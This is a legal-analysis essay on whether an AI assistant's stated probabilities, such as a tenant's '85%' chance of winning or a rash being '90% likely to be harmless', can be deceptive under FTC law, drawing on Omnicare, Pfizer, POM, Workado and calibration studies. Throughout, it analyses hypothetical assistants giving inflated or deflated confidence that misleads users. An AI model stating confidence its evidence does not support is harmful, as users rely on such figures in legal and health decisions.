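The FTC has already treated a consumer's odds as something a company can misstate. Credit Karma, a financial website, told members that they were "pre-approved" for credit cards. One of its emails admitted lower down that approval wasn't guaranteed, but added that 90% of pre-approved applicants got the card. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022) that for many of the "pre-approved" offers, the card companies had turned down almost a third of applicants. It charged that the claim of "90% odds" was false, misleading or unsubstantiated.

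The email had made a claim about applicants in general, and the FTC charged it as a claim about each consumer's odds. The FTC was applying the frequency reading to a decision that somebody else would make, much as a judge will decide the tenant's case. In January 2023 it finalized a consent order that required Credit Karma to pay $3 million and forbids the company to make any claim about a consumer's "odds or likelihood" of approval that is misleading or lacks a reasonable basis. Credit Karma neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court tested the theory. The FTC objected mainly to the word "pre-approved", and the company itself had put the 90% in its marketing.

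*Patel v. Zillow* is the American ruling that most helps companies. Zillow, a property website, publishes "Zestimates", values that an algorithm calculates for about 100 million properties without anyone inspecting them. Some homeowners complained that their Zestimates were too low and had scared off buyers. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed their claims under Illinois consumer protection law. Law360's *Consumer Fraud Takeaways from 7th Circuit 'Zestimates' Ruling* summarises the result as meaning that an estimate clearly labelled as one is not a statement of fact that can support a consumer fraud class action. A company would argue that a probability is plainly an estimate.

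But the 85% serves a different purpose from a Zestimate. A Zestimate is a best guess at a price, and Zillow separately stated that the median error of these guesses was less than 6%. A stated probability is more like that error rate than the price, because it is meant to tell the user how much uncertainty remains. If Zillow had known that its median error was 20%, "it's only an estimate" would have been a poor defence of the 6%. The court also reasoned that Zillow's estimates were more accurate overall when their errors favoured neither sellers nor buyers, whereas a complaint about overconfidence alleges errors that mostly go one way. According to Law360, older Illinois cases leave more room for liability when a speaker intends the buyer to rely on an opinion as fact.

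Credit ratings fall somewhere between a Zestimate and the tenant's odds, since they express in letters how likely a borrower is to repay. In a fraud case against Moody's and S&P, Judge Shira Scheindlin held that investors can challenge an opinion that had no basis, or one that the speaker did not sincerely and reasonably hold (Insurance Journal, 2009). She later called ratings "fact-based opinions", according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Scheindlin Allows Fraud Claims Against Ratings Agencies to Proceed*. In her view, an agency that issues a rating also states that it has analysed data and reached a conclusion from them. This matches the evidence reading, though the investors had far more reason than the tenant to assume that analysts had done the work.

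### Honest opinions that mislead

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the fullest judicial account of what an opinion implies in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing homes. Before selling shares, it said in its registration statement, the disclosure document that US securities law requires, that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, under a provision that covers untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a statement misleading.

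The Court largely sided with Omnicare on untrue statements. A sincere opinion that proves wrong is not an untrue statement of fact. A statement of opinion can be untrue, however, if the speaker does not hold the opinion or if the statement contains a false supporting fact. In the Court's example, a chief executive says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution "because we use a patented technology" that competitors lack. If there is no such patent, the statement is untrue even if she sincerely believes the claim about resolution. An assistant makes the same kind of mistake if it says "you have an 85% chance, because courts in your state side with tenants in most deposit cases" when the claim about the courts is false.

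The Court treated omissions differently. Omnicare argued that an honest opinion tells the listener only about the speaker's state of mind. The Court replied that a reasonable investor may also take it to convey how the speaker formed the view. If a company says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, the opinion can mislead even if it is sincere, because the investor expects it to fit the information the company has. The Court added in a footnote that a more specific opinion suggests a more thorough investigation. "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" implies more counting than "I believe we have enough supply". By that reasoning, "85%" implies more investigation than "you have a decent chance".

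The tenant could argue that the company left out a fact about the basis of the figure, for example that the assistant had consulted no data on deposit disputes, or that the company's tests had shown that the assistant's high figures for lawsuits were usually about 20 points too high. The Court requires an investor to identify a particular omitted fact that conflicts with what a reasonable reader would assume. It isn't enough to allege that an opinion was wrong or that the company didn't explain the basis for it.

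*Omnicare* interprets a securities statute, so it can guide a court applying Section 5 but does not bind it. The Court did say that its principles also apply in the common law of misrepresentation, and the securities provision, like Section 5, doesn't require proof of intent. The difference in setting is a bigger obstacle. Lawyers draft registration statements with care, and the Court contrasted them with the "baseless, off-the-cuff judgments" of daily life, which a chat with an AI assistant seems closer to. The Court also relied on the fact that a company knows its own business better than any investor does. An AI company knows nothing about the tenant's landlord, but unlike the tenant, it knows how its assistant produces such figures and how they have performed in tests.

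Justice Scalia, who agreed with only part of the majority's reasoning, would have limited implied claims about an opinion's basis mainly to experts and relationships of trust. He thought that even an expert implies only that he has investigated as much as he himself considers adequate. That standard is hard to apply to an assistant because it depends on the speaker's own judgement, and probably no one made such a judgement before the 85% appeared. The majority's test depends instead on the basis a reasonable reader would expect.

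### What "honestly held" could mean for a model

If the company is the speaker, it is natural to ask whether the company honestly holds the opinion. No employee has a view about this tenant, but staff can have a view about the assistant, such as that its figure is roughly right when it gives an 85% chance of winning a lawsuit. A company does not honestly hold that view if its own tests show that such tenants win 62% of the time, but it may hold the view sincerely if it never ran the tests. Under the honesty condition alone, companies would therefore benefit from not testing. The evidence reading removes most of that advantage, because an untested figure has little evidence behind it.

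Another candidate is the signal of likely error that researchers have found in some small models' activations. If that signal indicated 60% while the assistant said 85%, the assistant would resemble a speaker who says one thing and thinks another. But the known signals concern statements such as "I am 90% sure the deadline is 14 March", not the tenant's odds. In *Omnicare*, the Court also said that an opinion the speaker secretly disbelieved would not create liability if it turned out to be correct. This suggests, by analogy, that if an assistant's figures match outcomes, a different internal signal should not create liability.

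A third possibility is to ask the model the same question many times. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, instead of assuming one coherent view. It calculates the model's support for an answer as 1 minus the total probability of the views on which the prompt is true but the answer isn't. Suppose a user asks about a deadline, and the views on which the facts in the question are true but the deadline isn't 14 March have a combined probability of 0.3. The model's support for that date is then 0.7, so "I am 90% sure" would overstate it.

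A model that repeats an answer may have a settled view or may have only memorised a phrase. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) therefore also looks at neighbouring facts, and estimates the odds that a model's belief is "structured" if it gets both the target fact and its neighbours right. Suppose a model with a structured belief about deposit law answers each related question correctly 95% of the time, and a model without one does so 50% of the time. If the questions are independent, five correct answers multiply the odds of a structured belief by (0.95 / 0.5)⁵, or about 25. A structured belief can still be wrong, however, and a company could cite the model's consistency as proof of honesty.

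*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Herrmann and Levinstein, who would attribute beliefs to a model only if it met conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and not on the strength of a single verbal report. It also cites Freedman and Toni's finding that models' reported degrees of belief do not satisfy basic axioms of probability. An enforcer could test for this failure. Suppose the assistant tells the tenant he has an 85% chance of winning, then tells the landlord, who gives it the same facts, that he has a 70% chance. If winning is defined so that exactly one side wins, the two figures should add up to 100%. They add up to 155%, so together they overstate the chances by 55 points, whatever the true odds are. By repeating this test over many disputes, an enforcer could detect overconfidence without waiting for rulings.

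A company might object that its assistant holds no opinions and so can't be dishonest about them. *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* draws a similar distinction between human credence, meaning a person's degree of belief, and a model's reports of its own uncertainty, which it classifies as "preference-optimized language", wording that training has shaped to suit people's preferences. But the objection could backfire, because *Omnicare* treats every statement of opinion as affirming that the speaker holds it. If nobody held the 85%, the sentence would be false on the belief reading every time, even when the figure was accurate. That is a reason not to rest a case on the belief reading.

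An enforcer doesn't need to read a stated probability as the model's belief, because whether the model has a mind doesn't affect how many tenants win or whether there is data behind the figure. Some technical research on honesty doesn't rely on beliefs either. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) aims for a model's confidence to equal its expected accuracy, averaged over all the answers it might give to a question. This is the frequency reading, applied to answers instead of lawsuits. The belief reading remains useful mainly against a company that knew its assistant's figures were inflated.

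### Testing the readings on hard cases

Assistants often avoid numbers and say that a tenant is "very likely" to win. In 1964, the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent tried to give such phrases fixed ranges for the Central Intelligence Agency. According to The Actuary's *Communicating Uncertainty*, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6. "Very likely" is not on that list, and a court would probably accept a wide range for it, but that range has a lower limit. If only 40% of such tenants win, "very likely" is false on the frequency reading, whatever its exact meaning. If 75% win, an enforcer would have a weak case. The Credit Karma order covers a consumer's "odds or likelihood" of approval, so it isn't limited to percentages.

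Sometimes the user insists on a figure. If the assistant answers, "I have no data on cases like yours, but if you want a number, perhaps 85%", it has disclosed that its basis is weak. An enforcer then has little to argue under the evidence reading, and the reply is close to a correctly stated opinion whose limits the user understands. The Supreme Court has likewise said that a speaker can avoid misleading people by disclosing an opinion's basis or making clear how tentative it is. The disclosure also weakens the frequency reading, though an enforcer could still use that reading if the assistant gives the same inflated 85% to everyone who insists. If the assistant answers only "85%", the user's insistence doesn't weaken either reading, because the assistant has disclosed nothing about its basis.

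Suppose the assistant tells 1,000 tenants that they each have an 85% chance of winning, about 850 of them win, and one of the others complains. His figure was right on the frequency reading, and losing doesn't show that it lacked a basis or that anyone disbelieved it, but he may still feel deceived. The psychologist Teigen (2025) describes asking people to compare two forecasters, one who had used a positive phrase such as "it is possible" about a rise in the oil price and one who had said it was "not quite certain". When told that the price had risen, two thirds thought the first forecaster was more right, although he had conveyed the lower probability. If people judge a forecast by whether its wording suggested the event would happen, a tenant who heard "very likely" and lost will tend to think the assistant was wrong. Such complaints can help an enforcer decide where to look, but they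 can't show that the figures were false.

In the last case, the estimate is too low. An assistant tells 1,000 tenants that they have a 30% chance of winning, and many of them drop their claims, although 62% of such tenants win when they go to court. Motive is irrelevant under Section 5, so it doesn't matter that the company might call the estimate prudent or that it has no obvious gain from discouraging people. On the frequency reading, 30% is slightly more false than 85% would be. When an event has only two outcomes, understating the chance of one overstates the chance of the other, so these tenants are in effect told that they have a 70% chance of losing, when only 38% lose. Harm may be harder to prove, since a tenant who never sued can't show that he would have won. Even so, a rule that punished only inflated chances of success would give companies a reason to lower every estimate, which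 would hurt tenants with good claims.

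## What evidence a company must have behind a number

To prove that the tenant's 85% was false, an enforcer has to find out how often such tenants win. But under the FTC's substantiation doctrine, a company breaks the law if it makes an objective claim without a reasonable basis, even if the claim turns out to be true. The enforcer can therefore start by asking what evidence the company had before its assistant gave the figure.

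### The reasonable-basis rule

The doctrine dates from a 1972 case about a product for sunburn. Pfizer had advertised that the product would anaesthetise nerves in sunburned skin, and the FTC said the company needed a reasonable basis for this before claiming it. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, an early law review article on the decision, quotes the agency's warning that a claim without such support violates Section 5 whether or not it is true. How much evidence is enough depends on six factors, which the law firm Davis+Gilbert lists in its account of the case:

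- what sort of claim it is;
- what sort of product it concerns;
- how much consumers gain if the claim is true;
- how easily the company could gather evidence for it;
- how much harm the claim does if it is false;
- how much evidence experts in the field would expect.

In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC reasoned that a company making an objective claim about a product also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. That implied statement is material because consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had no such basis. A company that lacks a reasonable basis has therefore deceived its customers about its evidence, even if the claim is true.

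The FTC first decides what a reasonable consumer would take the claim to mean. It then asks whether the claim says or implies that the company has a particular kind of evidence. A company that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove it. If an assistant tells the tenant that "court records from your state show that tenants like you win 85% of the time", the company needs those court records, and a survey of landlords would not be enough. If the claim conveys no particular level of support, the FTC uses the Pfizer factors. It also expects companies to have evidence for reasonable readings they did not intend. This matters when an AI system produces a figure that nobody at the company intended.

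The company must have its evidence before it makes the claim. Suppose it never tested the legal odds its assistant gave, and found only after a complaint that 850 of the 1,000 tenants who heard "85%" had won. It would still have violated the rule. The FTC says that issuing a complaint is often inappropriate when later evidence proves a claim true, and that it may write a narrower order if such evidence emerges at trial. But it does not let a company create entirely new evidence to replace what it should have had. If the charge is instead that the 85% was false, the date of the evidence does not matter, and the 850 wins would be a good defence.

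### Scientific evidence for health claims

The FTC demands the strongest evidence for claims about disease. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice and supplements, advertised between 2003 and 2010 that its products could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. Its heart disease claims relied on a study of 19 patients with narrowed neck arteries. A measure of plaque fell by up to 30% in the ten who drank the juice for a year and rose by 9% in the nine who did not. Two larger randomised trials, with 73 and 289 participants, then found no significant difference on that measure. POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning the larger trials.

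The FTC distinguishes claims that a product works from claims that science has shown it works. It uses the Pfizer factors to decide how much evidence a company needs for the first kind. For the second, the company needs evidence that would satisfy scientists in the field. POM had made both kinds, and the FTC found that experts would require at least one randomised controlled trial for each, which randomly assigns some people to get the product and others to get a placebo or nothing.

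A federal appeals court largely agreed. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, Srinivasan (2015) wrote for the court that POM must have at least one such trial before it claims that a product treats or prevents a disease. The court struck down a requirement of two trials for every such claim, partly because the requirement could keep consumers from learning about benefits that a single excellent trial had demonstrated.

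POM argued that trials were too expensive. The court replied that a company can make a weaker claim, as long as it makes the limits of its evidence clear. Words such as "promising" and "preliminary" did not make those limits clear, because POM's advertisements described the results in wholly positive terms.

The suitable test for an assistant's statement that a rash is "90% likely to be harmless" is to compare many such estimates with diagnoses that doctors have confirmed. This does not require a randomised trial, because such trials test whether one thing causes another, and the 90% makes no claim about causes. The FTC accepted that lesser evidence might be enough for claims that assert no causal relationship. A company that advertised that its assistant's users recover faster would be making a causal claim, and would probably need a trial.

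### Advertised figures and abilities

The closest precedents for AI all concern companies' marketing. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General announced in September 2024 that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

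The parties settled under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its software's output in the next five years, it must either disclose what the measure means and how Pieces calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, including the risk of injury from inaccurate output. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, adds that Pieces agreed to make no unsubstantiated claims about accuracy and that the state will monitor its compliance.

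The duty to define the measure matters because a company can report a lower rate of "severe" errors by counting fewer errors as severe, without improving its summaries. Pieces paid no penalty and denied any wrongdoing. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately and that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement.

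Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy for its tool for detecting AI-written text, but the tests behind that number used the wrong kind of text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built or tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. Workado's customers mainly submitted marketing copy and other ordinary prose. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%.

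When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text as 53%, and an official compared it to a coin toss. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written non-academic texts that the model recognised, whereas the 74.5% figure also reflects how often it correctly identified human writing. Both figures are far below 98%, but the gap between them shows why a company should have to say exactly what its number measures.

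Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), it must have competent and reliable evidence, sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness", whenever it claims that its detectors are effective. It must keep records of where its test data came from, how it avoided overlap with the training data, and why the data suit the way customers are likely to use the product. It must also keep any tests that contradict its claims. The order lasts 20 years, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The FTC approved the final version by three votes to none.

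The FTC alleged that DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer, and without hiring lawyers to assess the quality of its legal features. The final order, which the commissioners approved in January 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence.

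Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, wrote a separate statement on the case, which appears in the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). He said the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as every other industry, and he did not object to a company honestly advertising something less than a lawyer. He added that customers had probably relied on inadequate contracts and court filings. The harm he described came from the chatbot's output, although the charge concerned the advertising.

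All three companies settled, so no court examined their evidence or ruled on the regulators' theories. The cases mainly show what kind of evidence regulators ask for. They don't establish that a company needs the same evidence for a figure its assistant produces in a conversation.

### Testing answers in advance

The wording of the 1984 statement is an obstacle for the tenant, because it covers objective claims "about the item or service advertised" and his 85% is about a lawsuit. An assistant's statement that it is 90% sure of a filing deadline fits that wording better, because it describes the reliability of the service. The FTC did order Credit Karma to have a reasonable basis for statements about a consumer's odds of approval, which depended on someone else's decision, but those statements were also marketing. The reasoning behind the doctrine still applies to both figures. The tenant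 would rely less on the 85% if he knew that nobody had ever checked such estimates.

A company can't check a sentence before its model produces it, but it can collect evidence in advance by testing the model. A manufacturer of kitchen thermometers similarly checks a thermometer against known temperatures before selling it, rather than checking every reading its customers will take. If a company tested its assistant on several hundred old deposit disputes before releasing it, it would have evidence before the tenant asked his question. That evidence would support the 85% if his dispute resembled the ones in the test.

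Unlike a thermometer, which measures only temperature, an assistant will estimate the odds of almost anything, so a good result on deposit disputes would be little evidence that its odds are reliable in custody cases. The company must also rely on the evidence it has. If a research team measured the assistant's calibration but nobody used the results to decide when it should state odds, the company could hardly claim to have relied on them.

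When an assistant takes a figure from a web page, the basis for that figure is whatever is on the page. The company should test whether the assistant copies such figures correctly and applies them to the right people. For example, a statewide deposit recovery rate of 85% would be a poor basis for estimating the odds that a tenant who left holes in the walls will get their deposit back.

### The Pfizer factors for a lawsuit and a rash

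The first two factors are the type of claim and the type of product. Both users received specific figures that they could not check themselves, which favours requiring solid evidence. The claim about the rash also concerns health. A general assistant might need less evidence than a service sold for medical advice, but that difference matters less once the assistant states a probability about a particular user's symptoms.

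The consequences of a false claim differ more. The tenant may lose the half of his deposit that the landlord had offered. The user with the rash may leave a serious illness untreated. False reassurance is usually worse than a false alarm, which might lead to an unnecessary doctor's visit. A company should therefore need stronger evidence before its assistant outputs "90% likely to be harmless" than before it outputs "this could be serious".

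The benefits of a truthful claim are a reason to require less evidence for it. A tenant disputing a small deposit can seldom justify paying a lawyer to estimate his chances, so an accurate estimate from an assistant would be valuable. In her statement on DoNotPay, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak hoped that AI would give consumers many services at lower cost. If the FTC demanded so much evidence that no assistant could discuss anyone's odds, tenants would lose accurate estimates as well as inaccurate ones.

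Evidence is much easier to obtain for deposits than for rashes. Many deposit rulings are in court records, although someone has to collect them and remove the outcomes before testing the assistant on them. Harmless rashes often clear up without anyone recording them, and the rashes that doctors examined most closely were probably the ones that looked suspicious. To test its 90% figure properly, the company might have to work with clinics and ask patients to describe their rashes to the assistant before they see a doctor.

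The cost of such a study counts in the company's favour under the Pfizer factors, but the possible harm should count for more. The POM court's reasoning about cost also applies here. A company that can't afford the study can have its assistant list warning signs and recommend a doctor without giving a percentage.

The last factor is what experts would consider reasonable. Statisticians would expect a probability to be compared with actual outcomes, and doctors would want the patients in that comparison to resemble the users. There is little agreement beyond that, and Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) observes that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing. On balance, a test on several hundred representative disputes would probably be a reasonable basis for the tenant's odds, but the user's 90% would need a clinical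 study.

### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases depends on how precise the company wants to be. If it expects a share p of the answers to be right and wants its estimate to be within a margin d of the true share, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. For answers marked 90% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385 cases. Other figures and margins require different numbers:

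| Stated probability | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 139 | 385 | 3,458 |
| 85% | 196 | 545 | 4,899 |
| 60% | 369 | 1,025 | 9,220 |

The assistant must have given a confidence of about 90% in all 385 cases. If it does so in one deposit dispute out of ten, the company has to test it on about 3,850 disputes to get 385. The company also needs a separate set of 385 for each kind of question, so 20 kinds would take 7,700 answers at the 90% level alone. The formula applies only if the cases are independent and resemble those of real users.

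A company needs far fewer cases to detect a large error. Suppose it tests 50 deposit disputes in which its assistant gave the tenant an 85% chance of winning, and 31 of the tenants (62%) won. With a margin of error of about 13 points, the true share is probably between 49% and 75%. That range is too wide to support a precise figure, but it rules out 85%. A company whose assistant is 23 points too confident about deposits therefore can't argue that the problem was too expensive to find.

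Very low error rates need a different calculation. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n independent outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1 in 100,000 and n is 300,000, that chance is just under 5%. A company that finds no errors in 300,000 outputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 100,000. If it finds one error, it needs to check about 474,000 outputs to make the same claim. If it finds none in 1,000 outputs, it can say only that the rate is below about 300 in 100,000.

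By the time of the settlement, Pieces had announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, but a summary counts as evidence only if someone qualified has compared it with the patient's record. At five minutes each, 300,000 comparisons would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers also miss errors, and if they missed one severe error in five, the company would need to check about 375,000 summaries.

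By the same arithmetic, to support "99% likely to be harmless", a company would need about 300 rashes that received this figure, none of them dangerous. For "99.9%" it would need about 3,000, so adding a decimal place to make the answer sound more authoritative requires ten times as much evidence.

### Real use, weak subjects and new versions

A large test doesn't help if its cases differ from the questions that users ask. Workado's mistake would have been just as large if the students had tested ten times as many research abstracts. A company that tests its assistant on decided deposit cases should limit its claim to disputes that reach a ruling, because those cases leave out the disputes that settled.

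Good overall results can also hide poor accuracy in one subject. Suppose a company tests 1,000 answers marked 90%, of which 900 are about general knowledge and 100 about tenancy law. If 837 of the first group and 63 of the second are right, the total is 900 and the assistant appears perfectly calibrated, but it is right only 63% of the time on tenancy law. With 100 cases, the margin of error is about 9 points, so chance does not explain the 27-point shortfall. The overall result would be a reasonable basis for a claim about the whole mix of questions, but not for the 90% a tenant sees on an answer about tenancy law.

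A company can't test every subject its users might raise. It can start with the common or dangerous ones, and have its assistant either avoid percentages on the rest or say that nobody has tested those percentages. It should also choose its subjects and measures before it sees the results. POM's study of erectile dysfunction used two questionnaires. The scientifically validated one showed no significant benefit, so POM advertised the result of the other, which had a single question and narrowly missed statistical significance. A company that calculated its calibration error in several ways and published only the lowest would be doing much the same.

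Finally, evidence goes out of date. In *Confidence Bench*, for example, the calibration error of Claude Opus 4.5 was twice that of its successor. New instructions or a new search tool can also make old test results unreliable. Workado's order requires the company to have timely evidence each time it makes a claim. A similar rule for assistants would require companies to test each significant update before release.

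Retesting costs much less than the first test because the company already has the cases and rulings. It still has to keep them out of the new model's training data and replace them when they become outdated. If a state starts requiring landlords to prove damage, more tenants will win there, and an assistant that was well calibrated on the old rulings will give them odds that are too low.

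## What users take a confidence statement to mean, and what disclaimers change

A stated probability that is false or has no basis is deceptive only if it is material and likely to mislead users who are acting reasonably. On both points, AI companies can say that they warn users that their assistants make mistakes. Whether this reply works depends on how the law treats general warnings and on what people believe when they read an assistant's answer.

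### The reasonable user

Reasonable consumers do not have to be suspicious. In a 1937 case about encyclopaedia sellers, the Supreme Court wrote that laws "are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious". The tenant is still protected even though he could have asked a lawyer to check the 85%.

A practice can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority, and that minority can be quite small. In a 1973 case about Firestone's tyre advertisements, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers. Suppose 850 of 1,000 tenants assume the assistant's stated 85% is too high and adjust it to about the true 62%, while the other 150 believe the stated figure. On the court's reasoning, the 85% figure could still be deceptive.

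The FTC's focus on the group a company targets usually helps children or seriously ill people, but it can also help the company. For example, the FTC judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

An AI company can argue that a general assistant is aimed at everybody, so the standard is the ordinary adult. That seems right for its advertisements but less convincing for an answer written for one person who has just described himself. If a user writes that he has had a rash for a month and can't afford a doctor, the assistant tailors its reply to a sick man with little money, although nobody at the company picked him out. No court appears to have decided whether tailoring by software counts as targeting. An enforcer might avoid the question by defining the group as people who ask an assistant for odds because they have no lawyer or doctor to ask. These people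 are less likely than average to notice a bad estimate.

### When the FTC needs a survey

In the 1980s, Kraft advertised that each slice of its Singles cheese was made from five ounces of milk, and stressed how much children need calcium. The statement about milk was true, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC concluded that the net impression was false, because the advertisements implied that a slice contained as much calcium as five ounces of milk. Kraft had by then added, in small type, that a slice had 70% of that calcium, but the FTC still found the advertisements misleading.

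In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), Kraft objected that the FTC had relied on its own reading of the company's advertisements instead of evidence of what consumers understood. A federal appeals court held that the agency may do this when an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. If the claim is less obvious, the FTC looks for outside evidence, such as surveys, expert opinion or consumer testimony. It considers such evidence whenever someone offers it.

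Under this approach, the FTC would not need a survey to establish that "you have an 85% chance of getting your deposit back" conveys an 85% chance, because the claim is express. It could probably also infer that the statement implies some basis for the figure. But the FTC would be wise to get evidence before alleging that users take the 85% to mean the company has tested such figures on real cases, because some users may assume this and others may never have thought about it.

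ICLE, the research centre that favours FTC restraint on AI, urges caution in inferring what a reasonable consumer expects in such a new and fast-changing market, and says some claims may require consumer testing. This is good advice about unstated assumptions, since someone who has used assistants daily for three years may read an answer quite differently from someone who started last week. The advice is much less persuasive when a system states its confidence as a number.

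A survey could test whether users think such estimates have been checked against real disputes. Half the respondents would see the assistant's answer with the 85%, and the other half would see the same answer with "you have a reasonable case" in its place. Suppose 45% of the first group thought someone had done that checking, compared with 20% of the second. Some people will agree with almost any suggestion, so researchers would have to subtract the 20%. That would leave 25 percentage points attributable to the number itself, well above the share the court mentioned in Firestone.

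### How much people trust an assistant's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's accuracy from its words alone. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional subjects, answered by the older models GPT-3.5 and PaLM2. Others saw short-answer trivia questions, answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

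In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations and consistently overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error of people's estimates was about 0.29, or 29 percentage points. The error was about the same whether or not people considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

The participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates separated the two with a score of only about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guesswork. The models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities of possible next tokens, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

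This is useful evidence against the argument that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. But an opposing expert would point to how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted the models' internal confidence to be spread fairly evenly from low to high, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and PaLM2 50%. Participants who had found chatbots to be usually right could not have known that these questions were harder than usual, which may explain some of the overestimation.

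In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations for another 179 people. An explanation might begin "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". With all three models, each step up in expressed confidence made people more confident that the answer was right.

People also trusted long explanations most, although these did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones had 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence. Length therefore matters for net impression. If the assistant puts its 85% after four paragraphs on deposit law, the tenant will probably trust the figure more than if it stood alone, even if none of the paragraphs is about how often tenants win.

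Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. In the experiment, each question appeared about equally often with each style of wording, whatever the model's confidence, although UC Irvine's (2025) summary gives the impression that participants saw wording matched to confidence. The researchers simulated this matching afterwards by keeping only the responses in which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their calibration was still generally worse than the models' own.

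The simulation suggests that a company could reduce the misunderstanding by changing a few words, without making its model more accurate. But nobody in the study spent time with an assistant whose wording reliably matched its confidence. People who did might learn to take "I am not sure" more seriously or stop noticing it.

The study also has a gap that matters for the tenant, because it tested confidence expressed in words, not percentages. A percentage leaves less room for disagreement about its meaning, but Steyvers and colleagues did not test whether people take a chatbot's "85%" at face value or knock off ten points out of habit. An enforcer would need to test that.

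### Whether the figure affects what users do

The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material. It also presumes materiality when the seller intended to make an implied claim, when the seller knew or should have known that consumers would need information it left out, and when a claim concerns a central characteristic of the product, such as its cost, quality or performance.

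An enforcer can use the presumption about central characteristics to get around the problem that the tenant's decision was about a lawsuit, not the assistant. How far users can rely on an assistant's answers is surely central to its performance. If users take the 85% to imply that the assistant is good at estimating odds, that implied claim is about the product and is likely to affect whether they keep using the assistant or pay for it.

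Kraft's own conduct helped show that its calcium claims were material. In a company survey, 71% of respondents called calcium content a very or extremely important reason for buying Singles. Kraft also kept running the ads after outsiders questioned them, and an executive credited the ads with the growth in sales. Internal research showing that users prefer an assistant that gives confident percentages would be comparable evidence against an AI company.

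An inflated figure can lead the tenant to refuse an offer he should accept. Suppose the deposit is $2,000, the landlord offers $1,000, and going to court costs $300 in fees and lost wages that the tenant won't get back. If his chance of winning is p, going to court is worth 2,000p − 300 dollars on average. At 85%, that is $1,400, so he should refuse the offer. At 62%, it is $940, so he should accept. The break-even point, 65%, lies between the two figures, so the 23-point error reverses his decision.

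If the landlord had offered only $200, the break-even point would have been 25%, and a tenant would have been right to sue at either figure. The legal test is whether a claim is likely to affect consumers' choices, not whether it changed each one. Settlement offers and court costs vary so much that, among 1,000 tenants, an error of 23 points will change the best choice for many, even though a company could cite cases like this one to argue that its errors seldom matter.

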